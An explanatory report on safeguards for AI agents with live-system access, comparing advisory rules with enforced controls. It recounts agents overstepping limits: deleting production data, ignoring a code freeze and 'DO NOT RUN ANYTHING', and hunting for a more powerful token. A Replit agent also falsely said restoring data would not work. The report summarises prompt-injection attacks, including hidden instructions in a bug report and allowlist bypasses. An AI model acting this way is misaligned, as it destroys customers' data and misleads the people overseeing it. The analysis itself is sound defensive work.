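# Security standards for AI agents with access to live systems, and how vendor claims compare with actual safeguards

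## How an AI agent reaches a live system

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and software carries them out through tools, with limited human direction. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and on its own it produces only text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, May 2026 guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows as the other parts of an agent. Businesses use agents to repair code, install software patches, sort support tickets and handle purchasing.

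An agent that repairs a booking website needs access to the website's servers and perhaps its database. The production system is the live system that a business and its customers depend on. Most software companies also keep a staging system, a copy on which staff try out changes before customers see them. The two often run the same software, accept the same commands and sometimes share an account at the same hosting company, with only a name or an identification number to tell them apart. A command that harmlessly empties the staging database would also empty the production database if the agent ran it there.

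AI agents have destroyed live data. In April 2026, for example, one deleted the database of the company PocketOS. Vendors advertise safeguards against this. How well a safeguard works depends largely on where it sits between the model's output and the database.

### One request, from sentence to deletion

When a developer asks a coding agent to delete the test orders from a staging database, her request goes first to the harness, the software that passes instructions to the model, runs its tool calls and can block them. The harness combines the request with standing instructions from the agent's maker, a description of each available tool and any files the agent has already opened, then sends it all to the model as one long text.

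The model returns more text, including a tool call, which is a short structured passage that names a tool and fills in its settings. For example, it might name the tool that runs database commands and specify a command to delete every row in the orders table in database 4471. The tool call is a proposal, so nothing has happened to the database yet. The harness can carry it out at once, check it against a list of banned commands, hold it until the developer clicks "approve", or reject it and pass the rejection back to the model.

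If the harness goes ahead, it sends a request to the company that hosts the database, using that company's programming interface (API), the set of commands its servers accept from other programs. The request includes a token, a secret string that proves the request is authorised. The host's servers check which account the token belongs to and what it permits, then either execute the command or return an error. They usually have no access to the developer's sentence or the model's reasoning. If 4471 is the production database and the token permits the command, the servers will accept the request and delete the ticket seller's real orders.

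The result returns as text, the harness adds it to the conversation, and the model proposes the next step. A long task can repeat this loop hundreds of times. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, which weakens any safeguard that relies on someone watching.

### Four parties, four places to stop it

Four parties are involved in that deletion. The model developer trains the model. The agent vendor sells the agent, including its harness, and may run it on another company's model. The infrastructure provider owns the servers, databases and programming interfaces the agent acts on. The customer, here the ticket seller, deploys the agent and gives it access. One company can fill two of these roles, as when a model developer sells its own coding agent.

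The model developer can intervene where the model writes its proposal. It can train the model to decline a dangerous command or ask first, and if it runs the model on its own servers, it can also screen inputs and outputs. Training changes how often the model makes bad proposals but does not rule them out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors note that models may bypass system-level instructions to reach an objective, and that the same prompt can produce different actions. The developer also cannot know that 4471 is a production database unless something in the text reveals it.

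The agent vendor controls the next step, since the harness can refuse any tool call the model writes. If the harness offers the model a tool called "delete database", it can block that tool. But many coding agents can run any command on the developer's computer, so the harness would have to detect which commands delete data. This is difficult because there are a great many ways to write a deletion, including a small program that the agent writes and then runs.

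The infrastructure provider, at the far end of this path, can refuse a token that does not cover the operation, require a second confirmation that the agent cannot give, or accept a deletion but keep the data for some days before erasing it. These measures work against any agent on any model, and they also guard against mistakes by employees. But customers often delete things on purpose, frequently through automated scripts, and a provider that blocks or delays every deletion will annoy many of them.

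Before the agent makes a request, the customer decides which tasks it gets, which tokens it can reach, whether a person must approve certain commands, and where the backups are. These choices depend on what the other three parties sell, even though the customer nominally has the most power of the four. For example, a customer cannot give its agent a token limited to the staging database if the infrastructure provider issues only tokens that cover the whole account.

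### Tokens, scopes and least privilege

A token's scope is the set of operations, environments and resources it permits. A narrow token might only allow its holder to read one staging database, while a broad one might allow every operation on everything in the account, including deletion and billing. Many services accept a token from whoever presents it, so an agent that finds a token in a file on a developer's laptop can use it just as the developer can.

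Least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs, is much older than AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors call strict adherence to it critical for agents because an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". Their examples of failure are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

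The agencies' most detailed scenario of how an agent comes to have excessive access involves an organisation that sets up an agent to handle purchasing. To reduce friction, the organisation grants it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, on the day of deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's access, including the power to change contracts and approve payments. A related problem arises when a system checks permissions only when the agent starts up, because the agent can then keep using access that a later check would refuse.

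An agent often uses a person's token, or one made for an old script, and the provider then cannot tell from its records which actions were the agent's and which were the person's. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) attributes this problem to access systems designed for long-lived human accounts, whereas an agent may exist for minutes, change its own software and act for many users at once. The coalition proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to facts a computer can verify, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model, with a new check at every critical operation.

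*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, asked industry how a company might identify its agents and what information about each one is essential. By August, NIST was saying that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them. It added that existing methods of delegating access, which let a person authorize one online service to act for them at another, can already handle many uses of agents. If that is right, much of the remaining work is to adopt these methods rather than invent new ones.

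Scope matters most for destructive operations, which delete or overwrite data or shut down a service. Some can be reversed. In a soft delete, for example, the provider marks data as deleted but keeps it for a set period, during which the company can recover it. Otherwise, recovery depends on a backup, a separate copy made earlier. Anything the company's customers entered after the backup was made is lost unless the company can reconstruct it from other records. The backup must also be out of reach of whatever destroyed the original. If the token that can delete a database can also delete its backups, or if the provider erases both together, the company in effect has only one copy.

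### The Model Context Protocol

Connecting an agent to a service used to mean writing separate software for each pairing of agent and service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for these connections. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, created it and released it as an open standard in November 2024. The service's operator, or anyone else, can write an MCP server, a program that presents the service's functions as a list of tools. Any agent that supports the protocol can then call those tools.

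Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, stresses that a typical MCP deployment involves more than a user and an application. It can include a host (the program the user works in), one or more MCP clients inside it and the servers they connect to, and the trust relationships between them may cross several organisations. For the ticket seller, the program that turns the model's tool call into a request to the database host might come from the database host itself, the agent vendor or a stranger who posted it online.

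The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not by itself determine what an agent may do. In the specification as it stood before a July 2026 revision, authorization is optional. Servers that an agent reaches over the web should follow the protocol's authorization procedure if they support authorization. Servers on the user's own machine should instead take their credentials "from the environment", meaning settings already present on that computer. A database tool on a developer's laptop therefore works with whatever token the laptop supplies, and if that token grants broad access, the protocol does not narrow it. The company IntuitionLabs, writing after the revision, still describes the authorization framework as optional and human oversight of tool calls as a recommendation.

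*AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026), a first draft for the OpenID standards group, describes how to add the missing check. An MCP server, or a gateway in front of it, would consult a separate policy service before running a tool. Each call is translated into a subject, an action, a resource and a context. The ticket seller's policy service would receive roughly "this agent, delete, database 4471, during a staging task", and could refuse the call. The check covers the call's parameters as well as the tool's name, because the same tool may be harmless with one database number and ruinous with another. However, it catches only calls that go through the gateway, so an agent that can also run commands directly on the laptop can bypass it.

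### Error and hijacking

A harmful request can enter this path in two ways. In the first, the agent produces the request without any attack, by misreading a vague instruction, supplying a plausible but wrong identifier, or finding a shortcut that satisfies the wording of its task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require a restart.

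An attacker can also take control of the agent. The method specific to language models is prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in text that the agent will read. It works because the developer's request and the contents of a web page reach the model in the same stream of text, and the model can't reliably distinguish instructions from material it is only meant to read. For example, an email can induce an agent that monitors an inbox to download malware. Search results and the output of other tools can also carry such instructions. The attacker needs no password because the agent already has access. Security engineers call this pattern the "confused deputy", in which someone without a privilege gets a trusted program to use it for them. The activity then appears in the logs as normal use by a trusted program.

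An attacker can also take over an AI tool by more ordinary means. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the thieves used an engineer's compromised computer to reach one of the exchange's internal AI tools, then used that tool to take over two colleagues' machines. Published accounts do not mention injected text. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* puts the loss at about $6.3 billion and quotes the security executive Ori Segal, who considered the AI tool the only new element; the other steps, including the abuse of an overly broad deployment permission, did not require a model.

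Agent errors and hijacking need partly different defences. A filter that looks for malicious instructions in incoming email does not stop an agent from choosing the wrong database by mistake. An access token without permission to delete the production database prevents that deletion in both cases.

### Guidance, standards, certification and regulation

Security rules for AI agents with access to live systems take four forms, which differ in who must follow them. Guidance is voluntary advice, such as the recommendation by the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A technical standard is a precise specification that engineers can build and test a product against, like the one Tulshibagwale and Olivier have in draft. A standard binds a company only if a contract or law requires it. Certification is an assessor's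 formal statement that a product or organisation met stated criteria at the time of the assessment. Regulation is a legal obligation that a public authority can enforce with penalties, whether or not the company agreed to it.

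## The PocketOS deletion and similar incidents

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to take bookings, collect payments and track their vehicles. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding agent then sold by Anysphere, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The cloud company Railway hosted PocketOS's databases. Most of the public record of the deletion comes from two interested parties. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the day after the deletion. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway within days in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

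### Nine seconds

On Friday 24 April the agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that one of its login details was not what the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk where a database hosted by Railway stores its files.

To do that it needed a token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, but it also permitted every other operation in Railway's API, including one called volumeDelete. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token and the ID of the volume that held the production database. The request didn't mention staging or production. Railway's servers accepted the token and deleted the volume, which Crane said took nine seconds.

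The backups that Railway kept for that volume disappeared with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. He alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some recent PocketOS customers were still paying through Stripe but no longer had an account in the restored database. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. It had recovered the data by Monday 27 April, according to a message from Crane quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

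Crane also asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had broken the rules it was given. Crane called this a confession, but it is weaker evidence than that word suggests, because the model composed the reply afterwards from the conversation, and the reply may not match what led to the delete request. One rule it quoted banned destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule does not cover deleting a disk at a hosting company. Another, apparently from PocketOS's own project rules, prohibited guessing. Crane says the quoted rules are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and his own, so they were probably in the agent's input when it acted.

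### Where the two accounts differ

Crane and Abdelwahab agree on the sequence of events. They disagree about what Railway had given its customers to protect themselves with.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it had unrestricted access. Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS's token had account-wide access, the broadest kind. Railway's *Public API* documentation supports him. An account token gives access to everything its owner can reach, a workspace token to one team's workspace, and a project token to a single environment within one project. Crane was therefore wrong about environments and resources but right about operations, because all three types limit where a token works and not what it can do there.

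The narrower project token probably would not have prevented the deletion. To manage the domains of its live service, PocketOS would have needed a token that covered the production environment. In September 2026, a Railway user posting as 0xsikipon reported in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes* that project tokens can create and delete volumes but not rename them. If this was also true in April, a project token for production could have deleted the same volume. It would have protected only PocketOS's other projects and environments.

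Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the backups partly because they use the word differently. Crane said that Railway stored backups in the same volume as the data, which to him meant that they were not backups. Abdelwahab said that Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, even those who haven't set up their own, and that PocketOS had all its data back. Both accounts can be true, because the backups PocketOS could see and restore were deleted with the volume, while Railway held the off-site copies. Abdelwahab also said that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. He does not explain why Railway needed more than 30 hours to find out whether it could recover the data.

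Crane also objected that the API deleted a production database without asking for confirmation. Abdelwahab replied that the API has always carried out any authenticated request, and that customers' automated scripts depend on this. O'Reilly's *When an Agent Deletes the Production Database* agrees with Railway, arguing that APIs exist for automation and that customers who want a person to confirm each deletion have to build that step themselves. This is a reasonable argument against a confirmation prompt but not against an undo period, since most scripts would run just as well if the provider kept the deleted data for two days. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions they made by hand in its dashboard, the website where they manage their servers, but it did not do the same for deletions made through the API.

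Railway's staff knew before the PocketOS deletion that the API and the dashboard handled volume deletion differently. On 13 April, a customer found two volumes attached to one database, tried to remove the spare through volumeDelete, and deleted the one with the production data. The customer's post, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), does not mention an AI agent. The customer asked whether Railway had any snapshot from before the deletion. A Railway employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard, but did not mention disaster backups. Railway's software later marked the thread as solved because nobody had replied.

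This exchange makes the recovery of PocketOS's data look less like a service customers could rely on. Two companies lost a production volume through the same operation within eleven days, and Railway recovered the data of the one whose founder had complained publicly to a large audience. The difference may have had a technical reason, but Railway has not given one in either place.

### PocketOS's share of the blame

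Many readers mainly blamed Crane, because PocketOS had left a powerful, long-lived token in a file that its agent could open and had no recent backup of its own outside Railway. Boran (2026), a columnist for the Irish site TechCentral, quotes the most popular reply to Crane's post, which called it a scathing indictment of AI and also "100% this guy's fault". Boran found this harsh but not entirely wrong.

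PocketOS is harder to blame for the token than for the backup. Crane says that nothing warned him how much the token could do when he created it. Abdelwahab largely concedes this, saying that the process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. A customer cannot be expected to guard a token carefully if he thinks it has little access. Still, the token did not expire, and O'Reilly advises issuing tokens on demand so that an old one found on a disk is useless.

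By February 2026 at the latest, Railway publicly warned, in its list of known backup limitations, that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. A customer posting as tlonny had raised the same worry on the company's forum well before the incident, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* described volumeDelete as permanent. PocketOS could have kept a daily copy with another company at little cost, and would then have lost at most a day of bookings. O'Reilly argues that customers of the largest cloud companies would not have got their data back at all after such a request unless they had their own backups.

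Crane also expected to be told that he should have used a better model, and pointed out that he was paying for Anthropic's flagship. He blamed Cursor too, which advertised guardrails against destructive commands. He cited a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed that failure to a bug in the mode that is supposed to restrict the agent to planning. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery of PocketOS's data, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

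Giving the agent a narrower token would not have been enough on its own. According to the O'Reilly article, the agent searched for a more powerful token when its access was too limited, and the same thing had recently happened at one of the author's clients. The article suggests running agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment where they can see only some of the files on a computer, but acknowledges that this makes them less useful.

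### What Railway changed and what it did not

Within a week, Railway made volumes deleted through its API recoverable for 48 hours, as those deleted through its dashboard already were. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), a notice of 1 May, announced the change and gave the PocketOS deletion as the reason. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups and would reconsider how it presents the choice of token. The change to API deletions partly meets one of the five demands at the end of Crane's post.

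The undo period helps only a customer who notices in time. PocketOS noticed at once, but a company that lost a little-used database on a Friday afternoon and discovered it on Monday morning would be too late. Recovery can also fail within the period. In mid-2026 an anonymous customer reported in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* that they had accidentally deleted the volume of a development database. They could attach the deleted volume only to an unrelated service, and did not get the data back.

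The period also does not cover every way of losing a volume's contents. In *Production Data Loss*, a customer posting as muckenhammer-create (2026) reported accidentally replacing a production volume on 7 May, after the change. A reply on Railway's forum explained that a deleted volume could be restored for 48 hours, but that if the customer had wiped it instead, there was "no path forward". Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide to protecting one common type of database, still stated in October that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The guide recommends that customers also export their own copies and store them elsewhere, since only those survive the deletion of a volume or a whole project. It also offers an option that saves a continuous record of changes in separate storage and can return the database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks, but customers have to switch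 it on beforehand.

Railway's tokens changed less. In August 2026 a user posting as dimau, in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, asked for a token that would let an agent read the production environment but not change it. The reply that Railway's forum displays as the solution, apparently from another user, was that no read-only tokens existed. It suggested relying on written instructions, as PocketOS had, and telling the agent to ask for permission before doing anything destructive.

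That answer was slightly too broad. Applications that connect to Railway through OAuth, a standard that lets users authorize one service to act for them on another, can request view-only access, according to Railway's *Scopes & User Consent*. In *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, a Railway employee told the user brezzy1337 that an OAuth token cannot delete a service unless a user has granted it administrator access. The employee added that personal API tokens, the kind a developer is most likely to have on hand, bypass this check.

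A customer could also create a separate account with a view-only role and give its token to the agent. In August a user posting as cubanx described testing such a token in *Project Viewer can read deployment logs in dashboard but CLI/API returns Unauthorized*. The token could read basic project information, but Railway refused it access to the build logs, which the same user could open in the dashboard. An agent asked to find out why a new version failed to start would need those logs, and a developer in a hurry might well give it a more powerful token.

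Railway recommends that agents use its command-line program or its MCP server instead of a raw API token. A user who connects through OAuth can choose which projects the agent can reach, and the tokens expire quickly. However, according to Railway's documentation, the MCP server marks destructive actions but relies on the customer's program to recognize the mark and ask the user for confirmation. The server also rejects project tokens, the narrowest of Railway's three ordinary token types, because it requires a user's identity. Railway advises customers to use the MCP server only in non-critical environments where possible.

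### Three other cases

In July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS deletion, an agent sold by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. Lemkin had been trying out the agent and posting about it online. Fortune reported that he had declared a "code and action freeze", which was meant to rule out any change to live systems, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent ran its commands anyway and wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. No barrier separated the development work from the production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was introducing automatic separation of the two, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

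Lemkin got his data back, although the agent had told him that restoring it would not work and he had at first believed it. Crane was similarly inclined to believe his agent's explanation. Lemkin's experience is a good reason to check an agent's statements about an accident against the provider's records before acting on them.

In July 2026 Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one PocketOS used, erased the database of a developer's personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's Reddit post about it. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and allowed it to run commands and repair problems in the database's structure. So the agent was working within very broad permissions, and Antipov reports no instruction that it disobeyed.

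The agent used Prisma, a program that manages changes to a database's structure. It ran a command that compares two versions of that structure using a "shadow database", a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds. The agent gave the live database's address as the address of the shadow database. Prisma then emptied all 22 tables and rebuilt the database from an outdated set of instructions, so two of the tables were lost entirely. A filter that looks for words such as "delete" would probably have let this command through, because only the address made it dangerous. A database login limited to reading would have stopped it. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources and had to rebuild the rest. Antipov gives the usual advice, including separate test databases and read-only access by default, but reports no change by Anthropic or Supabase.

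The deletion of a Swedish television series in October 2026 may not belong in this list. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed an Aftonbladet report in which unnamed sources said that a production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding a finished season of *The Challenge*, and that the agent had deleted the whole season a month before its premiere. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about AI being involved. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality* (2026) treated the claim as disputed on the same day. Other outlets were less careful. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* said in its first sentence that an agent had done it, and reported only further down that TV4 blamed "the human factor".

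*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported on 19 October that TV4 had then investigated and found that a person had deleted the season by mistake and that no AI was involved. Neither TV4 nor Aftonbladet's sources have published their evidence, but a named executive's account of an investigation is more credible than an anonymous tip. Nobody has described any instruction to an agent or said what an agent would have been doing on the server. In both accounts, the backup failed. The season had to be edited again from the surviving raw footage, and the premiere was postponed to 2027.

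### Counting incidents

The most cited attempt to count such incidents is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data security company Cyera. Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, using the AI Incident Database (a public catalogue of harms involving AI), OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and online discussions. They sorted the records with Claude Opus 4.7 and then reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system caused harm without any outside attacker.

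Halamish and Tokarev divide their incidents into poor access control (59), exposure of data and secrets (22) and real-world damage (137). These add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and they do not explain the difference. Deletion is the largest group within real-world damage, with 65 cases, mostly by coding agents. But the damage category also includes robotaxis that stopped in traffic and trading programs that lost money, so the headline number covers much more than agents with access to a company's servers. Some entries are based on a single user's complaint on a software forum.

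The collection also includes PocketOS. Halamish and Tokarev write that some of its data was permanently lost, but Crane had announced the recovery a month before they published on 28 May. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also notes, in its entry on the deletion, that Railway helped recover the data. This error in one of the best-documented cases is a reason for caution about the collection's accounts of lesser-known ones.

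Even a complete list of public reports could not show how often agents cause such accidents. Calculating a rate would also require the number of agents with access to production systems and the number of tasks they carried out, and Cyera has neither figure. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a steep rise from December, which they connect with the spread of coding agents. If the number of agents grew faster than the number of reports, each agent became safer. Press interest may also have grown, which would produce more reports from the same number of accidents. Halamish and Tokarev also argue, plausibly, that public reports undercount accidents because many companies never disclose them or never notice them.

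The count also can't be used to judge whether agents are more dangerous than the people they replace. Employees deleted production databases long before agents existed, but nobody has collected those cases in the same way. The customer who lost a volume on 13 April, for example, would not appear in Cyera's list. Cyera also has a commercial interest, since it sells Agent Guardian, which its *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) promotes as an answer to this problem. The collection is a useful catalogue of ways agents have caused damage, and readers can look up many of the cases, but a company cannot use it to estimate how likely its own agent is to delete its database.

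## Safeguards that advise and controls that enforce

PocketOS's agent broke a written rule against guessing. If its token had lacked permission to delete volumes, Railway's servers would have refused the deletion request no matter what the agent guessed. Vendors tend to call both the rule and the permission check "guardrails", although only the check would have prevented the loss of the database.

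An advisory safeguard is a rule given to the model as text, which works only if the model follows it. A probabilistic safeguard is a filter or classifier that catches only some bad actions. An enforced control is a restriction outside the model that blocks an action whatever the model outputs.

A customer can tell which of these a product offers by checking whether a restriction, such as "this agent cannot delete database 4471", would hold even if an attacker wrote the model's output. If nothing the attacker could write would delete the database, the control is enforced. An advisory safeguard makes the model less likely to produce the destructive text but does nothing once the model has produced it. A probabilistic safeguard stops some versions of the destructive action and lets others through. The test is useful to customers because it doesn't depend on how capable or well trained the model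 is, neither of which they can inspect.

Whether a safeguard advises or enforces depends on the specific restriction, not the product as a whole. The same feature can block an agent from editing files but only discourage it from running commands.

### Applying the test

A system prompt, the standing instructions that a vendor or customer gives the model, is advisory however sternly it is worded. Anthropic says in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that such instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the harness allows. A rule typed during a conversation is even weaker. Anthropic warns in *Permission modes* that its harness may drop the message containing the rule when it condenses a long conversation.

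A "plan mode" is advisory if the harness only adds the words "do not change anything" to the prompt. In Claude Code it can fall into any of the three categories. The harness normally blocks edits to source files until the user approves the plan, which is enforcement. But the agent may still run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) to explore, and by default a classifier decides which ones to allow. If the user started a terminal session with the option to bypass permission checks, neither the classifier nor the block on edits applies, and little remains except the instruction to plan. Bugs can have the same effect, as in the Cursor case of December 2025.

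Command lists are harder to classify. An allowlist names the commands an agent may run, and a denylist names those it may not. Ordinary code compares each command with the list, so the check is deterministic, but the text of a command doesn't reliably show what it will do. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, describe attacks that their team at IBM carried out in 2025 on two proprietary agent products. One product used an allowlist that left out commands its developers considered dangerous. The testers still ran code of their choice, because some permitted programs could start other programs. An allowed command that runs a project's tests has a similar weakness if the agent can rewrite the tests.

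Anthropic acknowledges that its own denylists can miss commands they are meant to block. For example, a rule that blocks commands starting with "git push", which sends code to a shared server, misses the same command with an option inserted before "push". The company says that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Yet *Permission modes* recommends a deny rule for anyone who wants a "hard guarantee". A deny rule provides that guarantee if it removes a whole tool, because the agent then cannot call it. A rule that matches the wording of commands works like a probabilistic safeguard, since it catches the usual form of an action and misses others.

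A classifier that screens actions is probabilistic, and so is human approval, although it feels like control. The harness can reliably hold an action until someone clicks "approve", but that person may not notice what is wrong, and sometimes the problem isn't visible to them. In one of the IBM tests, the attackers hid instructions in a bug report that the agent could read but that did not appear on the developer's screen. The product's makers had assumed that anyone who asked the agent to look at a report was consenting to everything it then did.

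A sandbox is an enforced control if the operating system applies its limits on files and network access. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe these limits as holding "even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing". But they may not cover every tool. According to the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, the sandbox's file rules apply to shell commands and any programs they start, but not to the agent's built-in tool for reading files. A customer who wants to hide a file of tokens from the agent therefore has to block both shell commands and the built-in tool from reading it.

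Many sandboxes also allow some actions to run outside them. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can ask to run an action outside its sandbox, and the user can let a second AI agent answer these requests. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox boundary doesn't change, but approved actions still run outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, and its judgement was the only protection for those it approved.

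A read-only token passes the test most clearly because the server refuses every request to change data, whatever the agent sends. This works only if the server checks the token properly and the agent has no access to a more powerful one. The token also restricts only changes, so the agent could still copy customer records to the wrong place.

Whether a soft delete enforces a restriction depends on what the restriction is. It does not enforce "the agent cannot delete the database", because the database still goes offline and the business stops. It can enforce "the agent cannot permanently erase the data within 48 hours", but only if the agent has no other command that erases the data immediately. Railway's undo period, for example, does not cover wiping a volume.

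### Gaps in enforced controls

A control that enforces its policy correctly can still allow harm if the policy is too lax. *KedgeFlow* (2026) describes a system that requires an agent to get separate authorization for each consequential operation, tied to one exact resource and one exact set of parameters. In one test with a deliberately lax policy, the system authorized and carried out an order to take a server out of use, the harmful outcome being tested.

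Controls can also be weaker than their names suggest. Both products that Eykholt and colleagues attacked ran the agent's code in containers, which should separate a program from the rest of the provider's systems. The testers reached internal storage from inside one container and found copies of code from other projects registered with the service. The other container allowed unlimited outgoing connections and kept data between sessions, so one user might have seen another's files. A customer should therefore attempt the action a control is meant to block in a test environment before relying on that control.

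The most common gap is probably a second route to the same resource. A sandbox that let PocketOS's agent read the token file and contact Railway would not have prevented the deletion. A control should therefore be as close as possible to what it protects. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in Illinois. It recommends enforcing the instruments' safe physical limits in the firmware or control software, or failing that in the tool the agent calls, rather than relying on the agent to respect them. A limit in the firmware applies to every program that moves the instrument, not only to the agent's tool. For a database, the equivalent is a check on the host's own servers.

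### Small failure rates over many tasks

Suppose a safeguard fails, on average, once in every 1,000 risky moments, meaning occasions when harm would follow if it did not work. If the failures are independent, the chance that it works 1,000 times in a row is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. In general, the chance that a safeguard with failure rate p fails at least once in n risky moments is 1 − (1 − p)^n. To keep that chance below 1% over 1,000 moments, the failure rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

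Independence means that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, but real failures cluster. A filter might miss only deletions written in one programming language, so a company whose agent never uses that language is safe while another is exposed every day. Even with the same average of one failure per 1,000 moments, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 moments could be as low as 0.1%, if all the failures always came together, or as high as 100%, if exactly one fell in each thousand. The 63% is therefore useful as a rough guide to scale but can't predict the risk for a particular company.

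*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large hijacking competition that produced good evidence of clustering. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several model developers, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre within NIST. Participants tried prompt injection through emails, web pages and code. To win, they generally had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

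These rates do not show how often agents are hijacked in ordinary use. Dziemian and colleagues treat them as an upper bound for single-turn attacks because participants could read the agent's conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually lack these advantages. The models tested are also no longer current. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026.

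Claude Opus 4.5's failures were far from independent. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it across 37 scenarios. If they had spread these evenly and each had independently had a 0.5% chance of success, about seven scenarios would have remained unbroken, but 24 did. Uneven effort may explain some of the difference, though the model was evidently much weaker in some scenarios than in others.

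Attackers can reuse whatever works. When the organisers reran a sample of successful attacks, those that had beaten Claude and GPT models worked on the same model again at least half the time. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A company that read a 0.5% success rate as one success in 200 attacks would badly underestimate the risk from an attacker who had already found such a text.

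### How carefully people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's August announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had earlier put the figure at 93%. Most of the requests are for harmless commands, which an ideal reviewer would also approve, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of what it reviews.

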